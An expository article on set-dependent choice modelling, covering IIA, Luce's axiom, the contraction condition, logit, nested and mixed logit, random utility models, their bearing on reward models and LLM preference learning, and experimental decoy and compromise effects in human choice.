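# Learning Choices That Depend on the Whole Set of Options

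## Offered sets, chosen items and item scores

Choice modelling is the study of how people choose items from a set of options and how to predict their choices. It developed in economics and psychology, and machine learning researchers now also use it. In *DeepHalo*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) list personalised recommendation and the alignment of large language models among its applications. Most choice models give every item a score, a single number computed from that item alone, and predict that people tend to choose items with high scores. This works as long as a person's preference between two items doesn't depend on what else is on offer. Sometimes it does, and the choice is then called set-dependent.

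Hao and Lewis (2024), in *Ethical choice reversals*, gave students problems in which this can happen. A hurricane has hit a small town, and the student must pick one of three rescue plans. Plan a has a 40% chance of saving 25 people, and plan b has a 30% chance of saving 33. In one version, the third plan, c, has a 40% chance of saving 22 people, which is plainly worse than a. In the other, the third plan, d, has a 25% chance of saving 33 people, which is plainly worse than b. Some students picked a when c was present and b when d was present, even though a and b were the same in both versions.

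The 51 students each worked through ten pairs of problems like this one, in random order, and reversed in this way in only roughly 10 to 20% of pairs. Carelessness alone should produce equal switching in both directions. But with third plans like c and d, 84% of the switches between a and b went towards whichever plan was plainly better than the third. When the third plan was worse than both a and b, the figure was only 33%. Plans a and b are also nearly tied, since each saves about ten people on average (0.40 × 25 = 10 and 0.30 × 33 = 9.9). Farmer, Warren and colleagues (2016), in *The Effect of Expected Value on Attraction Effect Preference Reversals*, found that such reversals fade as one option becomes clearly better than the other.

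### The choice function and the learning problem

The offered set Q contains the items a person can choose from on one occasion. In the rescue problem, Q is {a, b, c} in one version and {a, b, d} in the other. A choice function C assigns to every offered set Q a chosen subset C(Q). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on preferences requires C(Q) to contain only items from Q, and at least one item whenever Q is not empty.

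A single choice function returns exactly one item from every offered set, while a subset choice function can return any number. In *Learning Context-Dependent Choice Functions*, Pfannschmidt, Gupta and colleagues (2021) illustrate both with a search engine. A user who clicks on one result in a list makes a single choice. Deciding which results to display is a subset choice, because the list should be both relevant and diverse, and its best length can vary from query to query.

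*Learning Choice Functions* (Pfannschmidt, Gupta and Hüllermeier, 2019), an earlier paper from the same group, gives a formal test for set-dependence. A choice function is set-dependent if, for some two items and two offered sets that contain both, it returns the first item but not the second from one set, and the second but not the first from the other. The students who reversed on the rescue plans meet this test.

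Many papers describe choice as "context-dependent", where "context" means the other options on offer, not the prompt that a user gives to a language model or the situation in which somebody chooses. The term "choice set" is more confusing, because Zhang and colleagues use it for the items on offer, while Pfannschmidt and colleagues use it for the items picked.

The training data are pairs (Q₁, C₁), …, (Q_N, C_N), where each Q is an offered set and each C is the subset that somebody chose from it. The aim is to learn a choice function that predicts the chosen subset for new offered sets. People do not always choose the same way twice, so Pfannschmidt and colleagues assume a probability p(C | Q) of observing the choice C from the set Q. A loss function measures how far a prediction is from the observed choice, and the choice function is trained to minimize the average loss on the examples.

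Even a small catalogue has too many possible offered sets for a table that lists an answer for each one. Twenty items form 1,048,575 non-empty sets, and in real data an item may appear only once. The learner therefore uses features, which are numbers that describe each item, such as the probability and the number of lives in the rescue problem. Data about one item can then help predict choices involving items with similar features.

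A standard neural network takes a fixed-length list of numbers, but an offered set may hold three items or thirty. The list also puts the items in an order, which a set doesn't have. If the same three rescue plans arrive as (b, c, a) instead of (a, b, c), each plan should keep its score, with the scores listed in the new order. Mathematicians call this property permutation equivariance.

### From scores to choices

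Scoring the items one at a time removes both difficulties. Let U(x) be a per-item score, a number computed from the features of item x and nothing else. The same function U applies to every item, so the size of the set does not matter, and shuffling the items merely shuffles the scores. That convenience goes a long way towards explaining why per-item scores are so common. What is still missing is a rule that turns scores into a choice, and three are standard:

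- Take the item with the highest score, written argmax U(x) over the items x in Q. This gives a single choice, provided there are no ties.
- Take every item whose score reaches a threshold t, so that C(Q) = {x in Q : U(x) ≥ t}. This gives a subset choice whose size can vary. If no item reaches t the rule returns nothing, so strictly speaking it needs a fallback to count as a choice function.
- Draw one item at random, with probabilities that rise with the scores. The usual formula is the multinomial logit.

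In the multinomial logit the probability of item x is

p(x | Q) = exp(U(x)) / Σ exp(U(y)),

where the sum runs over every item y in Q, including x itself. The exponential makes every term positive, and dividing by the sum makes the probabilities add up to one.

Suppose a café offers tea, coffee and juice, and a customer's scores for them are 1.79, 1.10 and 0. The exponentials of these scores are about 6, 3 and 1. Dividing each by their sum, 10, gives the probability that the customer picks that drink, which is 0.6 for tea, 0.3 for coffee and 0.1 for juice. Only the differences between scores affect these probabilities, because adding the same constant to all three scores multiplies each exponential and the sum by the same factor.

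Now let the café run out of juice, or let it add lemonade with a score of 2.30, whose exponential is about 10. The scores of the other drinks stay fixed and the probabilities become:

| Offered set | Tea | Coffee | Juice | Lemonade | Tea : coffee |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tea, coffee | 0.667 | 0.333 | – | – | 2 : 1 |
| Tea, coffee, juice | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 | – | 2 : 1 |
| Tea, coffee, juice, lemonade | 0.3 | 0.15 | 0.05 | 0.5 | 2 : 1 |

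The first row is an instance of the Bradley-Terry model, which is simply the multinomial logit for offered sets of two items. With only a and b on offer the formula simplifies to

p(a | {a, b}) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(U(a) − U(b)))).

Tea's score is 0.69 higher than coffee's, so the Bradley-Terry formula gives tea a two-thirds probability of being chosen. Reward models usually use the same formula. Developers train these models on human choices between AI answers, then use them to train an AI system.

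### Independence of irrelevant alternatives

Lemonade takes half of the customer's choices in the last row, and it takes them from the other drinks in exact proportion. The ratio of tea to coffee never moves. The psychologist Duncan Luce made this a general condition in 1959, and it goes by the name of independence of irrelevant alternatives, or IIA. For any two items a and b, and any two offered sets Q and Q′ that both contain them,

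p(a | Q) / p(b | Q) = p(a | Q′) / p(b | Q′).

IIA can fail even when no preference reverses. Suppose a customer picks tea three times as often as coffee when juice is available, and twice as often when it is not. The customer prefers tea to coffee in both cases, but IIA fails because the ratio changes.

Luce's own choice axiom treats a choice from a large set as if it had two stages. The probability of picking a from Q equals the probability that the pick from Q is in a smaller set R containing a, multiplied by the probability of picking a from R alone. In the café, the pick is tea or coffee with probability 0.9, and tea is picked from those two alone with probability 0.667, so the probability of picking tea from the full menu is 0.6, as before. Cerreia-Vioglio, Lindberg and colleagues (2020) show in *A Canon of Probabilistic Rationality* that this axiom is equivalent to the equation of ratios.

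They also restate Luce's main theorem. Suppose that in every choice between two items, each has some chance of being chosen. Then the choice probabilities satisfy IIA if and only if there are per-item scores that reproduce all of them through the multinomial logit. So anyone who fits a logit with per-item scores has assumed IIA, however elaborate the network that computes the scores. Conversely, a person who obeys IIA and never rules an item out chooses as if each item had a fixed score.

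This restriction comes from using a score U(x) that depends only on the item, not from the logit formula. With a set-dependent score U(x, Q), computed from the item and the whole offered set, the same formula can produce any pattern of positive choice probabilities. As Zhang and colleagues explain, it is enough to set U(x, Q) to the logarithm of the probability of choosing x from Q. This does not show how to learn such a score from a limited number of examples, which is the hard part.

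The economist Kenneth Arrow has a condition with the same name. In the form that Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues discuss, it contains no probabilities and restricts only which items a person may choose from each set. They prove that Luce's axiom is equivalent to Arrow's condition on the items that have any chance of being chosen, plus a consistent way of breaking ties among them. The tie-breaking requirement goes beyond Arrow's condition, which doesn't restrict how often a person picks each of several equally good items.

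### The contraction condition

For choices without probabilities, a simple counterpart to IIA is the contraction condition, which requires that a person who chooses an item from a large set also chooses it from any smaller set that contains it. In symbols, if R is a subset of Q and x belongs to both R and C(Q), then x belongs to C(R). Philosophers and economists also call this condition property α or Chernoff's condition.

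Choosing the highest-scoring item satisfies the condition, because an item that scores higher than everything else in Q also scores higher than everything else in R. Choosing all items above a threshold satisfies it too, because the item's score and the threshold are the same for Q and R.

The rescue plans show how a reversal violates contraction. A student who picks a from {a, b, c} and b from {a, b, d} must, by contraction, pick both a and b from {a, b}. This is impossible in single choice, so the condition fails whatever the student would pick from {a, b}. In subset choice the condition can still hold, because the student could accept both plans from {a, b}. A further condition, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls property β, rules out that pattern. It requires that if two items are both chosen from a small set, then both or neither are chosen from any larger set that contains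 it.

The contraction condition is very restrictive. With three items, there are 24 single choice functions (two possible choices from each of the three pairs, and three from the full set), and only six satisfy the condition, one for each way of ranking the items. With four items, there are 20,736 single choice functions, and only 24 satisfy it.

### Human set effects and tasks that need the whole set

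A student could satisfy contraction on the rescue plans by comparing a and b, deciding once, and ignoring the third plan. That some students don't is an empirical finding, and the evidence on such effects is mixed. Rath, Srinivasan and Srivastava (2025), in *The attraction effect in perceptual decision-making*, point to a growing number of studies in which an inferior third option had a weak effect or even the opposite one. Researchers also disagree about whether people make a mistake when they reverse a preference because of a third option. Howes, Warren and colleagues (2016), in *Why Contextual Preference Reversals Maximize Expected Value*, argue that we should expect these reversals from a person who calculates imprecisely and sensibly uses comparisons with the third option as extra evidence.

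In other tasks, the correct choice depends on the set by definition, not because of human psychology. Pfannschmidt and colleagues give the example of the medoid, the point in a set with the smallest total distance to the others. For points on a line at 0, 4 and 5, the total distances are 9, 5 and 6, so the medoid is 4. If the point at 0 is replaced with one at 9, the totals for 4, 5 and 9 are 6, 5 and 9, so the medoid is 5. The choice between 4 and 5 depends on the third point, just as the choice between a and b depended on the third rescue plan, but here the switch is correct.

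The knapsack problem, another of their examples, is to find the most valuable collection of items that fits within a weight limit. Suppose the limit is 10, item a weighs 6 and is worth 7, and items b and c each weigh 5 and are worth 5. When all three are offered, the best choice is b and c together, worth 10. When c is removed, the best choice is a alone. Removing c therefore changes b from chosen to rejected, which violates the contraction condition.

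Picking the odd one out is the plainest case of a choice that depends on the whole set. Among a cat, a dog and a hammer, the hammer is the odd one out. If a saw replaces the dog, the cat becomes the odd one out, so it makes no sense to ask how odd a hammer is on its own.

This difference affects whether a per-item score is good enough. On the rescue plans, such a score gets most choices right, and the minority it misses are close calls. When the task is to pick the medoid or the odd one out, an item has no fixed value to estimate, and more data does not change that.

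Some human choices fall between these cases. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a dinner guest, Erna, who politely declines the last apple in the fruit basket but would have taken it if there had also been an orange. Her choices violate contraction, but they are hardly irrational, because taking the last piece of fruit is a different act from taking one of two. One could restore a fixed preference by describing the apple more fully, as "the last piece of fruit" in one case and "an apple, with an orange left over" in the other. But a model can determine whether an apple is the last piece of fruit only if its input includes the whole offered set.

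## Why a score per item cannot represent set-dependent choice

A cat, a dog, a hammer and a saw form four sets of three, and each set has a clear odd one out:

| Offered set | Odd one out |
| --- | --- |
| Cat, dog, hammer | Hammer |
| Cat, dog, saw | Saw |
| Cat, hammer, saw | Cat |
| Dog, hammer, saw | Dog |

Suppose a model gives each item a fixed score U(x) and picks the item with the highest score. It can't get both the first and third sets right, because the first requires the hammer to score higher than the cat and the third requires the opposite. More generally, the item with the highest score is picked from all three sets that contain it, but it is the odd one out in only one of them. So no model of this kind gets more than two of the four sets right, while random guessing gets one and a third right on average.

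### One ranking for every offered set

The argument works for any items. Each item's score is the same in every set, and the model picks the item with the highest score from each offered set. If the model picks a from a set that contains b, then U(a) > U(b), so it cannot pick b from any other set that contains a.

Tied scores allow an exception, but not a useful one. If every item has the same score, a tie-breaking rule that takes the whole set as input could produce any choice at all, but that rule would then determine every choice and the scores would have no effect. If ties are instead broken in a fixed order, the model again chooses according to a single ranking.

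With per-item scores, the multinomial logit obeys IIA because all items in a set share a denominator, which cancels from the ratio of any two probabilities and leaves exp(U(a) − U(b)). On the odd-one-out task, if the training data contain the four sets equally often, the best-fitting logit gives each item a probability of 1/3, which is no better than guessing. The fit is best when each item's average predicted probability matches how often it is the right answer. Each item is right in one of its three sets, and equal scores give it an average probability of 1/3. The usual training loss, the negative logarithm of the probability of the observed choices, is convex in the scores, so no other scores fit better.

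### Fixed and moving thresholds

A fixed threshold on the scores gives a fixed list of acceptable items, and the chosen subset is every item on that list that is available. No fixed list can reproduce the knapsack example, where item b belonged to the best load when c was available but not when c was gone.

The threshold could also move with the set. A teacher might pass every pupil who scores above the class average, so that a pupil who passes in one class would fail in another. Such a rule can violate the contraction condition by choosing both a and b from {a, b, c} but only a from {a, b}. But it cannot change the order of the items. If the rule chooses a and rejects b from one set, then a has the higher score, and the rule cannot choose b and reject a from another set, whatever the threshold. The knapsack problem requires this reversal, because the best load from {a, b, c} includes b without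 a, while the best load from {a, b} includes a without b.

To represent set-dependent choice, a model must let the other items change the differences between scores, not just take the whole set as input. Suppose U(x, Q) = f(x) + g(Q), where g(Q) is some summary of the set. This score changes with the set, but g(Q) adds the same amount to every item. It therefore has no effect on which item scores highest, and it cancels in the logit. With a fixed threshold t, it only moves the threshold to t − g(Q). Pfannschmidt and colleagues show that one of their own models reduces to this form if all its parts are linear.

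### More layers, other losses and weighted sums

These proofs hold however the model computes U, so extra layers or clever non-linearities cannot remove the restriction, as Rosenfeld, Oshiba and Singer (2019) point out in *Predicting Choice with Set-Dependent Aggregation*. A larger network can approximate a more complicated function of x, but its output still depends only on x.

Changing the loss function doesn't help either. Learning to rank, the field that trains models to order search results, has three families of losses. A pointwise loss measures the error on one document at a time, a pairwise loss compares the scores of two documents, and a listwise loss uses the scores of the whole list. *SetRank* (2019) notes that most traditional methods in all three families still score each document separately. These methods follow an old principle of information retrieval, that documents should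 be ranked by each one's own probability of meeting the user's need. *Learning Groupwise Multivariate Scoring Functions Using Deep Neural Networks* (2018) likewise separates the choice of loss from the choice of scoring function, and finds that researchers have varied the loss far more than the scoring function.

Training with a listwise loss does not make a per-item score depend on the set. During training, the other documents in a list affect how each document's score changes, but once training ends, U is a fixed function and the other documents have no further influence. The logit is an example, since its loss includes every item in the offered set. Rosenfeld and colleagues group a listwise method with the models that escape IIA because its loss captures dependence on the set. This is a little generous, because the method's predictions still obey IIA if the trained model scores one item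 at a time.

Combining several scores, say one for price and one for quality, does not remove this limit if the weights are fixed, because the sum v₁f₁(x) + v₂f₂(x) is still a single number computed from x alone. Rosenfeld and colleagues note that this applies to bagging and boosting, two standard ways to combine models. The limit disappears only if the weights or the scores can change with the set.

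*Rationalizing Choice Functions by Multiple Rationales* (Kalai, Rubinstein and Spiegler, 2002) studies how many rankings are needed to explain single choices when each offered set can have a different ranking. In one of its examples, a diner orders chicken when the menu has only steak and chicken, but steak when it also has frog's legs. Two rankings are enough to explain this, one for menus with frog's legs and one for menus without. If a person always takes the second-cheapest of N wines, the number of rankings required is the base-2 logarithm of N, rounded up, so 1,024 wines require ten.

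Choosing the medoid takes many more rankings. For an odd number of points on a line, the medoid is the middle point, and Kalai and colleagues prove that choosing the middle item takes more than N − 6√N rankings. With 10,000 points, that is more than 9,400. No choice function needs more than N − 1 rankings, but the share that need fewer tends to zero as N grows. A model would also need a rule for which ranking to use for each set.

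### Counting the choice functions

There are 20,736 single choice functions on four items, because the six pairs, four triples and one set of four allow 2⁶ × 3⁴ × 4 combinations of choices. A per-item score can represent only the 24 that satisfy the contraction condition, or about 0.1%. *Irrational Random Utility Models* (2024) uses a 1971 result by the economist Amartya Sen to explain that the functions that satisfy this condition match the possible rankings one to one for any number of items. With five items, there are 120 rankings and about 310 billion single choice functions.

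The gap is larger for subset choice. If empty choices are allowed, there are 2ᵏ possible choices from a set of k items. Multiplying these counts over every set that four items can form gives 2³² subset choice functions, or about 4.3 billion. Scoring each item and choosing those above a fixed threshold can produce at most 16 of these functions, one for each possible list of acceptable items.

A moving threshold can represent many more functions. For each of the 24 rankings, it can select up to one item from each single-item set, up to two from each pair, and so on. This gives at most 24 × 2⁴ × 3⁶ × 4⁴ × 5 functions, or about 358 million, which is 8% of the total. None of these functions contains a reversal.

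These counts overstate what a per-item score loses in practice, because most of the 20,736 functions are haphazard and nobody chooses that way. The restriction also makes choices easier to learn. Kalai (2003), in *Learnability and rationality of choice*, proves that a learner can find a choice function based on a ranking of N items from a number of examples that grows in proportion to N. A learner that assumed nothing would have to see nearly every offered set, and the number of sets doubles with each new item.

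### Three meanings of "pairwise"

Researchers use the word "pairwise" for three quite different things, and only some of them escape the limit.

The term "pairwise" often describes a method's training data. RankNet and SVMRank, two well-known ranking methods used as baselines by Rosenfeld and colleagues, learn from comparisons between two items. Training raises the score of the preferred item relative to the other. Both methods still give each item a single score, so they cannot represent set-dependent choice.

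"Pairwise" can also mean a preference function P(a, b), which takes two items and returns the probability that a person prefers a to b. The only constraint is that P(a, b) and P(b, a) add up to one. Such a function can represent cycles, which no per-item score can. In Condorcet's paradox, for example, a third of people rank three answers in the order 1, 2, 3, a third in the order 2, 3, 1, and a third in the order 3, 1, 2. Two thirds then prefer answer 1 to answer 2, two thirds prefer 2 to 3, and two thirds prefer 3 to 1.

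Liu, Long and colleagues (2025) prove in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* that, if there are no exact ties, some per-item score agrees with every pairwise majority if and only if the majorities contain no cycle, such as one majority preferring A to B, another B to C, and another C to A. Cycles are fairly rare with three answers. When the researchers drew the population shares of the six possible rankings at random, about 6% of the draws produced a cycle. With many answers, and at least three people who each rank them at random, a cycle is almost certain.

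A preference function on pairs does not say what anyone will choose from three items. It needs an extra rule, and in a cycle there is no obvious one. If one person's choices from pairs form a cycle, any item they pick from all three is one they rejected in a pair, so their choices violate the contraction condition. Sometimes the pairs do suggest a choice. In one example from Liu and colleagues, three answers form a cycle, but a fourth beats them with 53%, 52% and 51% of the votes. A rule that picks the answer that beats all the others would choose the fourth.

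Finally, a model can score x by adding up terms that compare x with each other item in the offered set. This pairwise model does depend on the set, because replacing c with another item can change the sums for a and b by different amounts and flip the preference between them.

### Dog, cat and feline

*RLHF and IIA* (Xu, Dong and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which a score per item fits people's choices from pairs but not their choices from three options. A system guesses a person's favourite pet with one of three messages ("dog", "cat" or "feline"). One model of the population is a logit with equal scores for all three messages. The other has equal numbers of dog lovers and cat lovers. Cat lovers don't care whether the message is "cat" or "feline", and dog lovers who see only those two pick one at random.

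| Offered set | Logit with equal scores | Half dog lovers, half cat lovers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Dog, cat | 1/2, 1/2 | 1/2, 1/2 |
| Dog, feline | 1/2, 1/2 | 1/2, 1/2 |
| Cat, feline | 1/2, 1/2 | 1/2, 1/2 |
| Dog, cat, feline | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 1/2, 1/4, 1/4 |

The two models give the same probabilities for every pair, so pairwise choices from anonymous people cannot distinguish them if each person makes only one choice, however many people are asked. The models give different probabilities for the triple, and there the logit is clearly wrong because it predicts that adding a synonym for "cat" reduces the share of people who choose "dog".

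Training the logit on triples doesn't fix the problem. To reproduce the shares 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4, the exponential of dog's score must be twice that of cat's. The logit then predicts that two thirds of people prefer "dog" to "cat" when those are the only options, although the population is evenly split.

Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis (2025) prove a more general version in *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity*. Suppose each person's score for an item is a weighted sum of its features, and half the population has weights exactly opposite to the other half's. If one half prefers a to b with probability p, the other half does so with probability 1 − p, so the average is 1/2 for every pair, however strong the preferences are.

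Choices from three options do reveal how strong the preferences are. Suppose formal, neutral and casual answers have feature values of 1, 0 and −1, and half the people put a weight of k on formality while the other half put −k. The logit formula gives the neutral answer a share of 1 / (1 + exp(k) + exp(−k)), which is 33% when k is 0, 24% when k is 1 and 12% when k is 2. In a choice between any two of the answers, each gets 50% whatever k is. Chidambaram and colleagues restate an earlier theorem that the whole distribution of weights can be recovered if an unlimited number of people each make one choice from three options. The theorem requires that the features vary enough, that the options shown are unrelated to people's tastes, and that very extreme tastes are not too common.

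They also tested this on simulated people who each made one choice and had one of three personalities, two of which were exact opposites. For each of the opposite groups, the best trained model predicted the group's preferences with 58% accuracy when people chose from three phrases, compared with 52% and 55% when they chose from two. For the third group, accuracy was slightly lower with three phrases, at 63% compared with 65%. The gains were small, and models trained with the true group labels reached 71 to 77%, so although the groups can be identified in theory, training was still far from finding them in practice.

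Pairwise comparisons can be more informative if the same person answers more than once. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (Saravanan, Salla and Kota, 2026) describes three populations that all produce a 50/50 split. In the first, everyone answers at random; in the second, half the people firmly prefer each option; in the third, nobody has a preference but the form requires a choice. Asking each person the same question twice identifies the second population, because only its members always repeat their answers. To separate the other two, the form has to let people say they have no preference.

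For the pets, repeating one question would still not be enough, because equal logit scores don't necessarily mean that people answer at random. If everyone has a fixed ranking of the three messages, and all six rankings are equally common, the shares are the same as in the logit column. Asking the same person about both "dog" against "cat" and "dog" against "feline" would help. In the divided population, each person would either choose "dog" both times or reject it both times, so the two answers would always agree. They would agree two thirds of the time with the six fixed rankings, and half the time if people answered at random.

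### Nested and mixed logit

Economists encountered the same problem decades ago. In Gérard Debreu's 1960 example, a commuter is equally likely to take a red bus or a train. If the company adds a blue bus, the commuter should still take the train half the time and split the other half between the two buses. The nested logit handles this by sorting similar options into groups, or nests. *Behavioral Foundations of Nested Stochastic Choice and Nested Logit* (Kovach and Tserenjigmid, 2021) explains that, in this model, a person chooses a nest first and then an item within it.

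Let u(x) be the exponential of item x's score, and let S be the sum of u over the items on offer in a nest. The model picks a nest with probability proportional to S^η, where η is a positive number that may differ between nests, and then picks x from that nest with probability u(x)/S. Suppose "dog" is in one nest, "cat" and "feline" are in another, and u is 1 for all three. The nests have weights 1 and 2^η, so the probability of "dog" is 1 / (1 + 2^η). If η is 1, the model is an ordinary logit and this probability is 1/3. The probability is 0.41 if η is 0.5, and it approaches 1/2 as η approaches zero.

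Multiplying the two steps together shows how this model escapes the limit. The probability of x is proportional to u(x) × S^(η−1), so its score is in effect

U(x, Q) = log u(x) + (η − 1) log S.

When η is below 1, every item in a nest loses some of its score as more items from that nest join the offered set. The score therefore depends on the set, but only in a limited way. The ratio of two items' probabilities never changes if they are in the same nest, and if they are in different nests, adding items from a third nest doesn't change it. So among any three items, at least one pair has the same ratio with and without the third.

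The modeler also has to decide what the nests are. Kovach and Tserenjigmid show how to infer them from choice data, by treating two items as similar if the ratio of their choice probabilities stays constant across offered sets. Other researchers let items belong to several nests at once, but Kovach and Tserenjigmid find that, without further restrictions, such a model can fit any choice data and so explains very little.

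The mixed logit takes a different approach and treats the data as coming from several types of people. If type z makes up a share w(z) of the population and has scores U_z(x), then

p(x | Q) = Σ w(z) × exp(U_z(x)) / Σ exp(U_z(y)),

where the first sum runs over types and the second over the items in Q. Suppose that dog lovers are nine times as likely to pick "dog" as "cat" or "feline", and that cat lovers are nine times as likely to pick either cat message as "dog". With equal numbers of each, "dog" and "cat" get 50% each as a pair. When "feline" joins them, "dog" gets 43.5% and the other two get 28.2% each. The ratio of dog to cat rises from 1 to 1.54, even though each person obeys IIA exactly. "Feline" takes most of its share from cat lovers, who were not choosing "dog" much anyway.

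A failure of IIA in pooled data is weak evidence that any one person's preferences depend on the set of options. If the data identified who made each choice, the learner could give each person a separate score per item without losing accuracy.

### Random utility and regularity

The logit and the mixed logit are both random utility models. *Random Utility and Limited Consideration* (2018) defines a random utility model as a probability distribution over rankings. The chooser draws a ranking at random from this distribution and takes the highest-ranked item on offer. The distribution can describe different people or one person whose tastes vary from day to day.

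The logit fits this definition. Xu and colleagues explain that if one adds a random number to each item's score, drawn independently from a bell-like curve called the Gumbel distribution, and then picks the item with the highest total, the choice probabilities are exactly those of the logit. For a mixed logit, one first draws the person's type and then does the same.

All random utility models obey regularity, the condition that adding an option never raises the probability of choosing an option already in the set. This is because any ranking that puts a first in a larger set also puts a first in every smaller set that contains a, so p(a | Q) is at least p(a | Q ∪ {z}) for any added item z.

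The odd-one-out task violates this condition. When the only options are a cat and a hammer, neither is the odd one out, and a person might pick each half the time. Adding a dog should raise the hammer's probability to one. No mixture of rankings can produce this increase. A mixture also can't exceed the limit of two correct answers in four, because its expected accuracy is the average accuracy of its rankings.

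Applied researchers usually assume that η is at most 1, which makes the nested logit a random utility model. When η is above 1, it may not be one. If "dog" has a weight of 9, "cat" and "feline" each have a weight of 1, and η is 2 for the cat nest, then "cat" has a 10% chance against "dog" alone and a 15% chance once "feline" is added, because the cat nest's weight rises from 1 to 4. Kovach and Tserenjigmid interpret values of η above 1 as a sign that the options in a nest complement each other, and cite a study of product bundles that found such a value.

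Under random utility, if nobody ranks a rescue plan above one that is plainly better, the third plan never wins, and people choose a over b exactly when they rank a above b, whichever third plan is present. Plan a should therefore have the same share in both versions, and people should switch from a to b as often as from b to a. Hao and Lewis's students mostly switched towards the plan that was plainly better than the third. Neither a mixture of stable tastes nor random variation in taste explains this. The attraction effect, in which adding an inferior option raises the share of the option that beats it, directly violates regularity.

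## What experiments with people show about the effect of the other options

A shop sells two beers. One costs $1.90 a six-pack and has a quality rating of 65, and the other costs $2.80 and has a rating of 75. Neither is both cheaper and better, so the choice depends on how much the customer cares about price and quality. The beers can be plotted on a grid with price on one axis and quality on the other. For decades, researchers have added a third option at different points on grids like this and counted how choices change. Three positions have effects named after them, and Pfannschmidt and colleagues draw all three on a grid of price and quality. In the table below, the third beer is always closer to the $2.80 beer than to the $1.90 one.

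| Effect | Third beer | What tends to happen | Breaks IIA? | Breaks regularity? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Similarity | $2.90, quality 76 | The $2.80 beer loses more than the $1.90 beer | Yes | No |
| Attraction | $3.10, quality 75 | The $2.80 beer gains share | Yes | Yes |
| Compromise | $4.00, quality 88 | The $2.80 beer gains relative to the $1.90 beer | Yes | Only if its own share rises |

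The $3.10 beer costs more than the $2.80 beer and is no better. Researchers call such an option a decoy. The option that beats it is the target, and the remaining one is the competitor.

### Similar options

The psychologist Amos Tversky argued in 1972 that a new option takes most of its share from the options it resembles. In his model, elimination by aspects, a person considers one feature at a time, such as a low price, and drops every option that lacks it until only one is left.

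Suppose a customer considers price first half the time and buys the $1.90 beer. The other half of the time, the customer considers quality first and picks at random between the $2.80 and $2.90 beers. Adding the $2.90 beer then leaves the $1.90 beer's share at 50% but cuts the $2.80 beer's share from 50% to 25%. The ratio of the $1.90 beer's share to the $2.80 beer's share doubles, so IIA fails, but neither share rises, so regularity holds. A population with fixed tastes can produce the same numbers, as it did with the pet messages.

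*Adding Asymmetrically Dominated Alternatives* (Huber, Payne and Puto, 1982) lists earlier studies that found the similarity effect both in individuals and in pooled data. It also describes a 1963 experiment by Becker, DeGroot and Marschak in which choices among gambles broke IIA but obeyed regularity. As late as 1977, Luce wrote that regularity was the only general property of choice probabilities that no experiment had refuted.

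### Dominated options

Huber and colleagues refuted it with decoys. They asked 153 business students to choose between options within six categories (cars, restaurants, beers, lotteries, camera film and television sets), with each option described by two attributes. In one beer problem, the target cost $1.80 and had a quality rating of 50, while the competitor cost $2.60 and had a rating of 70. The decoy was worse than the target. It cost either $1.80 with a rating of 40 or 30, or $2.20 with a rating of 50 or 40.

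Only about 2% of choices went to a decoy, but in comparisons between groups of students, adding one raised the target's share by an average of 9.2 percentage points. The share rose in 18 of the 24 comparisons. The average gain was largest for television sets (16 points) and smallest for lotteries (2 points).

Decoys that were worse than the target only on its weaker attribute, like the $1.80 beers with low ratings, raised the target's share by 13 percentage points, while decoys that were worse only on its stronger attribute, like the $2.20 beer with a rating of 50, raised it by 4. One explanation is that people judge a difference against the range of values on offer. Adding a beer with a rating of 40 widens the range of quality from 20 points to 30, so the target's 20-point disadvantage may look smaller.

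*Choice Set Effects* (Dean, 2022) describes a later model by Bushong, Rabin and Schwartzstein that makes this idea precise. An option's score is a weighted sum of its values on each attribute, and the weight of an attribute falls as its range grows. For example, two options with values (2, 1) and (1, 2) tie when both attributes have a weight of 1. Adding a decoy at (2, 0) widens the range of the second attribute from 1 to 2 and leaves the first unchanged. If the weight of the second attribute falls to 0.75, the first option scores 2 + 0.75 = 2.75 and the second scores 1 + 1.5 = 2.5. The model then predicts a choice of the first option, which equals the decoy on the first attribute and exceeds it on the second.

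The students' choices fit this account only partly. A decoy rated 30 stretches the range further than one rated 40, but the more extreme decoys did not have a larger effect. Huber and colleagues concluded that range could not be the whole explanation.

Simonson (1989), in *Choice Based on Reasons*, proposed that people who can't decide look for a choice they can defend, and that beating another option outright is an easy reason to give. He divided 372 students at random into groups that saw different versions of each problem:

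| Option | Share with no decoy | Share when it beats the decoy | Share when its rival beats the decoy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Beer, $1.90, quality 65 | 31% | 43% | 19% |
| Beer, $2.80, quality 75 | 69% | 77% | 55% |
| Car, 24 mpg, ride quality 83 | 39% | 62% | 23% |
| Car, 33 mpg, ride quality 73 | 61% | 76% | 33% |

Each of the four options gained share when it beat the decoy, which violates regularity. With the cars, the majority choice also changed. The decoys had a larger effect on students who expected the class to evaluate their choices than on students who were promised confidentiality, but they affected both groups.

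Simonson also asked a smaller group to think aloud. One student, who had rated the importance of distance 10 out of 10 and variety only 4, first chose the nearest of three supermarkets. The student then noticed that the third supermarket was both closer and better stocked than the second, and gave this as the reason for switching to the third. This is only one person's account.

### Middle options

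Simonson also predicted that an option would gain share when it became the middle one. In the television problem, every student could choose a $350 set with a picture quality of 85 or a $299 set with a picture quality of 80. In one version, the third set cost $503 and had a picture quality of 100, which put the $350 set in the middle; 51% of students chose it and 23% chose the $299 set. In another version, the third set cost $146 and had a picture quality of 65, which put the $299 set in the middle; 48% chose it and 43% chose the $350 set. Across five product categories, an option's share was on average 17.5 percentage points higher when it was in the middle, and the difference was statistically significant in nine of eleven cases.

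The television results violate IIA, but they can't show that both middle options broke regularity. For both to have done so, each television's share when only those two were on offer would have to be lower than its share as the middle option, which was 51% for one and 48% for the other. The two shares would then add up to less than 99%, but they must add up to 100%.

A mixture of fixed tastes can reproduce these shares, but only with an odd pattern of preferences. Regularity requires the $350 set to have a share of about 51 or 52% when only it and the $299 set are on offer. The $503 set must then have taken nearly all of its 26% from the $299 set. That would mean almost everyone who bought the most expensive television would otherwise have bought the cheapest one rather than the middle one. It seems more likely that some students' preference between the $299 and $350 sets changed.

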